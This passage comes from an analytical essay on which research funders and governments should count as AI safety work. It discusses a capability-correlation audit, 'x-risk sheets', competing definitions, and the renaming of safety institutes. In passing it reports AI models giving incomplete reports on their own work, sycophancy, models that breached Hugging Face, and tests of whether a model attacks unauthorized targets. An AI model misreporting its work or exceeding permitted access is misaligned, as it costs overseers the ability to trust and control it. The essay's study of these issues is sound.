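All of the audited models also date from 2024 or earlier, before models that reason at length and carry out long tasks became common. Later evidence about the trend is indirect. Yao and colleagues' experiments suggest that sycophancy depends partly on how developers train a model, not only on its capability. GPT-6.2 Astra's reports on its own work were less complete than GPT-6 Astra's, which fits the idea that some faults persist or get worse in newer models. But that compares only two models, while the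 audit covered dozens. Correlations can also change as models improve. Ren and colleagues suspect that some older robustness tests measured something distinct from general ability in earlier models and only later began to measure it. Someone would have to repeat the audit on models from 2025 and 2026 before a funder could rely on its figures for them.

### Properties that improve with capability anyway

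One objection is that a property can be vital to safety and still improve with capability. A nurse who asks a model about a dose needs a correct answer, and it makes no difference to the patient whether the developer made the model accurate through safety research or by making it bigger.

Ren and colleagues accept that such properties can matter, but argue that if bigger models will be more truthful anyway, safety researchers should work on the problems that will remain. They add that a more capable model isn't necessarily safer overall, because its knowledge of dangerous subjects grows along with its truthfulness.

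This answer is useful to a donor, who needs to know what an extra dollar would change. It is less useful to someone with a deadline, because a correlation shows only which models do better, not whether any of them is good enough. Suppose a model gives a dangerous wrong answer to 20 percent of medical questions, and ordinary progress halves the rate every two years. The rate would take more than eight years to fall to 1 percent. If hospitals start relying on such models in three years, research that lowers the rate to 1 percent sooner is worth paying for, even though ordinary progress would eventually do the same.

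A correlation also doesn't show that greater capability caused an improvement in safety. The companies that train the most capable models may also spend the most on making them safe, in which case capability and safety would rise together without one causing the other. The audit offers a partial check because the team also tested 27 base models, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained to act as chatbots. Among these models, TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability, and MT-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.64. This means that much of the link exists before developers do most of their safety training.

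A more direct method is to apply a safety technique to one model and record what else changes. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) recommended this two years before the audit. Suppose two techniques each raise a model's safety score from 60 to 70. The first leaves its capability score at 50, and the second raises it to 65. Only the first clearly improves safety relative to capability, which is what differential progress requires. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep doing this. They note that in research on damaged images, an early team proposed scores that controlled for general ability, but later work drifted back to scores that did not. They prefer benchmarks on which extra capability doesn't help.

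RLHF exposes a difficulty with both approaches, because two careful evaluators could reach opposite verdicts on it just by choosing different measures of capability. InstructGPT made up facts less often than GPT-3 but did worse on some standard tests, so by those measures RLHF looks like a clear example of differential progress. But RLHF also made language models much easier to sell. Capability scores based on exam questions leave out commercial appeal, which may be the main way a technique speeds up AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika avoid this mistake by counting training on users' preferences as capabilities work, since users prefer smarter models.

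Ren and colleagues' data also can't support their conclusion that alignment theory, the attempt to reason from large future dangers to present research problems, is a counterproductive guide for research. Their alignment benchmarks mostly measured whether people liked a chatbot's answers, which can't show whether a powerful system would pursue the wrong aim when nobody was watching. They also left out several areas that lacked established benchmarks, including work on understanding models' inner workings and on finding behaviour that someone has hidden in a model. The audit is good evidence against some popular tests, but much weaker evidence against the research those tests were supposed to represent.

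### Asking for a written argument

Many projects have no benchmark, so their defenders have to rely on argument. Hendrycks and Mazeika tried to make such arguments more honest with a questionnaire they call an "x-risk sheet". Researchers fill it in and publish it with a paper they think reduces existential risk (x-risk), meaning dangers that could permanently destroy humanity's prospects.

The sheet has 15 questions. Eight concern the project's long-term effect on advanced AI, six concern the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for anything else. Researchers must describe a future situation in which the work could prevent a sudden, large loss of life, or at least be highly beneficial, and name a way it could bring dangerous AI closer. For other questions, they tick a box if, for example, the approach depends heavily on human reliability, or the work helps with general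 goals such as reasoning, planning or helpfulness. A tick usually indicates a weakness, but no single answer is decisive.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five papers as examples. One paper, on a project called Jiminy Cricket, introduced 25 text adventure games in which people had labelled actions as right or wrong, to test whether AI agents behaved morally. Under the question about possible harm, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that the team had made a widely used software library generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently, which helps capabilities research. Under the last question, they added that the effect was small because similar tools already existed. The admission is useful, but they were assessing a project they had worked on themselves.

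If Ought had filled in such a sheet for Elicit, it could reasonably have claimed to work on AI that improves people's reasoning and forecasting, one of the safety areas that Hendrycks and Mazeika list. But it would have had to tick the box for general goals, because Elicit helps with research of every kind, and probably the one for human reliability, because much of Elicit's protection depends on users checking its steps. These ticks wouldn't have disqualified Elicit, but a donor who saw them would have known to ask who used the tool and how often those users checked its steps.

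Critics think the sheets will produce more safetywashing. One compared them to the safety questionnaires for student psychology experiments, which most students filled in just before the deadline to fit what they had already planned. The critic cited a paper on using AI to forecast world events, whose sheet suggested that better forecasts would help political leaders cope with the turbulence AI causes. The critic had spent about two years building a forecasting platform with questions about AI and had concluded that the work did little for alignment. The critic argued that the team behind almost any AI paper could think of some situation in which it would help, if the reasoning could be that general. The critic also argued that if sheets became common, researchers would feel pressure to write about safety even when they had nothing to say about it.

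A colleague of Hendrycks replied that reputation and vagueness are much easier to exploit than written answers. Without a sheet, the forecasting team might still have told funders that its paper was relevant to safety, and nobody outside those conversations could have objected. The colleague wanted sheets only for papers that claim to be about safety or seek safety funding, and expected reviewers to challenge the answers.

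The colleague's argument is stronger, because in the critic's own example the claim about forecasting was open to challenge only once the team had written it down. But someone has to challenge such claims. A funder that files the sheets unread will get the box-ticking the critic described, while one that rejects applicants with weak answers will soon get more careful answers. The sheet also lacks a question about whether a company would pay for the work anyway, the consideration that most weakened the case for spending safety money on InstructGPT and on Elicit as a product.

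### Which harms count

If people disagree about what "AI safety" covers, neither measurement nor argument can settle whether a project is AI safety work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. On this definition, work against biased hiring software counts as much as work against a takeover by superintelligence.

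They defend it against two narrower ideas that they find in how researchers and organisations behave. The first is that AI safety is about catastrophes from future systems, which would exclude much work on bias, privacy and misinformation. The second is that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that makes aircraft and power stations less dangerous. This would exclude proposals for laws and theoretical work on why an advanced AI system might seek power.

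Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition of AI safety best explains what existing safety research has in common and which would do most to reduce harm. They point out that small and large harms often have the same source. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained both, so learning to prevent one may help prevent the other. They also note that most technical work uses existing models. If only work on future catastrophes counted as AI safety, each team would also have to assume that its results will carry over to future systems, and researchers unwilling to assume this would be outside the field.

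Some people will worry that a broad definition of AI safety takes money away from work to prevent catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose its automatic priority but would still win funding whenever it was the best way to reduce harm. They suspect that it often wouldn't be.

This reply assumes that funders can compare very different harms well. A committee that ranked all harms on one list might come to favour those it could count, such as unfair loan decisions, over those whose chance it could only guess at, such as an AI takeover. A donor who reserves money for catastrophes may be trying to prevent this, much as a charity for one rare disease keeps its funds from going to more common ones. Such a donor can accept the broad definition of AI safety and still give the budget a narrower name, such as "catastrophic risks from AI".

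Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is one of the broadest that anyone has seriously defended, but it still excludes work that promotes human flourishing, however valuable that work is. NLLB-200 is meant to help people communicate, and AlphaFold is meant to help biologists. Neither aims to reduce harm from AI, so neither counts as AI safety work under this definition.

The definition is also generous because it depends on what a project aims to do. OpenAI's founders sincerely hoped to protect people from a monopoly on AI, so research supporting their plan would count as AI safety, even if Hoffman was right that the plan made the danger worse. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can accept this because they want funders to judge each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent, so counting as AI safety would be no reason to fund it.

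A survey of published research also supports a broad view of AI safety. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large academic databases in November 2023, followed references from 11 influential works, and narrowed nearly 2,800 results to 383 papers, which they sorted into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as mislabelled training examples. Others dealt with deliberate attacks, poor monitoring, or robots and programs that take dangerous actions while learning. Only a small part of the research discussed human extinction directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of making technology reliable, and that people who doubt the extinction scenarios should feel welcome in the field.

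The survey shows how varied the work is, but it doesn't establish how the term "AI safety" should be used. Its search terms included words beginning with "robust", so it was bound to find many papers on reliability. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that it mostly left out preprints, company research and online forums, where much of the discussion of advanced AI takes place. Some reliability research would also do badly in the audit. Scores on one test of how well vision models cope with unusual photographs had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' ordinary accuracy.

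The boundary between AI safety and AI ethics affects who works with whom. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to sort the papers into "safety" (such as alignment and robustness) and "ethics" (such as fairness and accountability). About 45 percent fell into each group and under 10 percent into both. They report that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one group. But about half of the researchers with two or more papers had a mix of safety and ethics work, so individuals move between the groups more often than that figure suggests.

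In February 2025, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, wrote that he preferred the term "responsible AI" to "AI safety" because safety depends on how people apply a technology. An electric motor can drive a dialysis machine or guide a bomb, and people don't ask whether motors in general are safe. He wanted people to focus on harmful uses, such as fake sexual images of real people.

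The comparison works well for limited systems, which do little until someone uses them. It works less well for the models that breached Hugging Face, since no customer was using them. "Responsible" is also at least as easy to claim as "safe". A company can call itself responsible because it has a complaints department, but if it claims to have reduced a particular harm, others can check.

### The tests and the seven cases

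The table applies the three tests to the seven cases. The measurement column is the most speculative, because the audit concerned benchmarks for models, while several of the cases are policies about sharing. For those policies, the entry describes what someone could measure.

| Case | Does it measurably improve safety relative to capability? | Is there a specific argument that it reduces danger? | Does it aim to reduce harm from AI? |
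|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding plan | Nobody has measured it; it would require knowing whether sharing spread power or sped up rivals | Yes, but it depends on defenders beating attackers who have the same AI | Yes |
| Step-by-step release of language models | Unknown; someone could count the serious problems that only public use revealed | Good for detection and monitoring, weak for frequent product launches | Partly, alongside profit |
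| RLHF | Depends on whether commercial appeal counts as capability | Good for the early experiments, weaker for popular products | Yes for the early research, partly for products |
| Elicit | Unknown; it needs a comparison with an undivided system built on the same models | Good for research on supervising steps, weaker for literature search | Partly |
| AlphaFold | No; accuracy at predicting proteins is not a measure of AI safety | Only as evidence that people could do without general AI | No |
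| Open-weight language models | Unlikely near the frontier; small research models may help safety research more than capabilities | Good for small, fully documented models, weak near the frontier | Sometimes |
| AI tools for defenders | Yes, where defenders repair more flaws than attackers gain | Yes | Yes |

Most of the cases include some work that passes the tests and some that doesn't. For example, "RLHF" covers both a 2017 experiment with simulated robots and a thumbs-up button in 2025, and the written argument for one doesn't apply to the other. Funders who approve a whole organisation or research area at once will therefore pay for both kinds of work. They would do better to judge projects one at a time, though an organisation can still move unrestricted money between projects.

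The tests also give conflicting results. OpenAI's founding plan passes the test of aim but has no measurable results, which is a reason to be wary of good intentions. A small, fully documented open model may fail the test of aim because its maker has no interest in safety, yet pass the test of argument because it is useful to alignment researchers. In that case, a donor should go by the argument.

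Tools for defenders do best, but not equally well. GPT-5.5-Cyber's advantage over GPT-5.5 was largest on the test closest to attacking, which would count against treating it as a purely defensive tool. Paying people to write and install patches would do much better, since attackers gain little from a patch once everyone has installed it.

The tests are useful at different stages of funding. A funder can check a project's aim in minutes, which is enough to decide that a translation model belongs in another budget. The written argument is more useful for choosing between applicants. Measurement mostly has to wait for results, so it helps funders decide whether to renew a grant. Requiring applicants to state before they receive any money what result would show they had failed could also discourage exaggeration.

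### What governments and funders call it

The British and American governments have moved away from the word "safety". Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and that the institute would not deal with freedom of speech. The United States also founded an AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department turned into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with rules that had held companies back.

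The international summits also dropped "safety" from their names. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. France then held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The scientific report that governments commissioned at the first summit kept "safety" in its title, and its second edition came out in 2026 as the *International AI Safety Report*.

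The institutes' work changed less than their names. In 2026 the British institute was testing whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets it had no permission to attack, which counts as AI safety research under all the definitions above. The American centre was measuring the hacking ability of Chinese open-weight models. Counting official uses of the word "safety" would suggest that interest in it collapsed in 2025, even though much of the testing continued.

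Renaming an institution can gradually change what its staff feel free to study. Hacking and weapons fit easily under "security", but sycophancy fits less well because a chatbot that flatters its users isn't attacking anyone. An institute for standards and innovation also aims to help its country's industry, which may conflict with publishing bad news about that industry's products.

Private funders can avoid some of this by keeping separate budgets. Open Philanthropy, which funded OpenAI's early work and much of Ought's, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It supports work to reduce the dangers of advanced AI through its Navigating Transformative AI fund, and medical research through a different fund. A team building a successor to AlphaFold can then ask for money because the tool would help patients, without inventing a connection to AI risk. People who know something about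 medicine would judge its application against other medical research.

Separate budgets work less well for a project like Elicit, whose developers could apply to either fund by describing the project differently. Funders could split the cost, using the safety budget for the experiment on supervising steps and the science budget for the literature search. A separate safety budget also doesn't guarantee that the money goes to safety, since Open Philanthropy's unrestricted grant to OpenAI came from such a budget.
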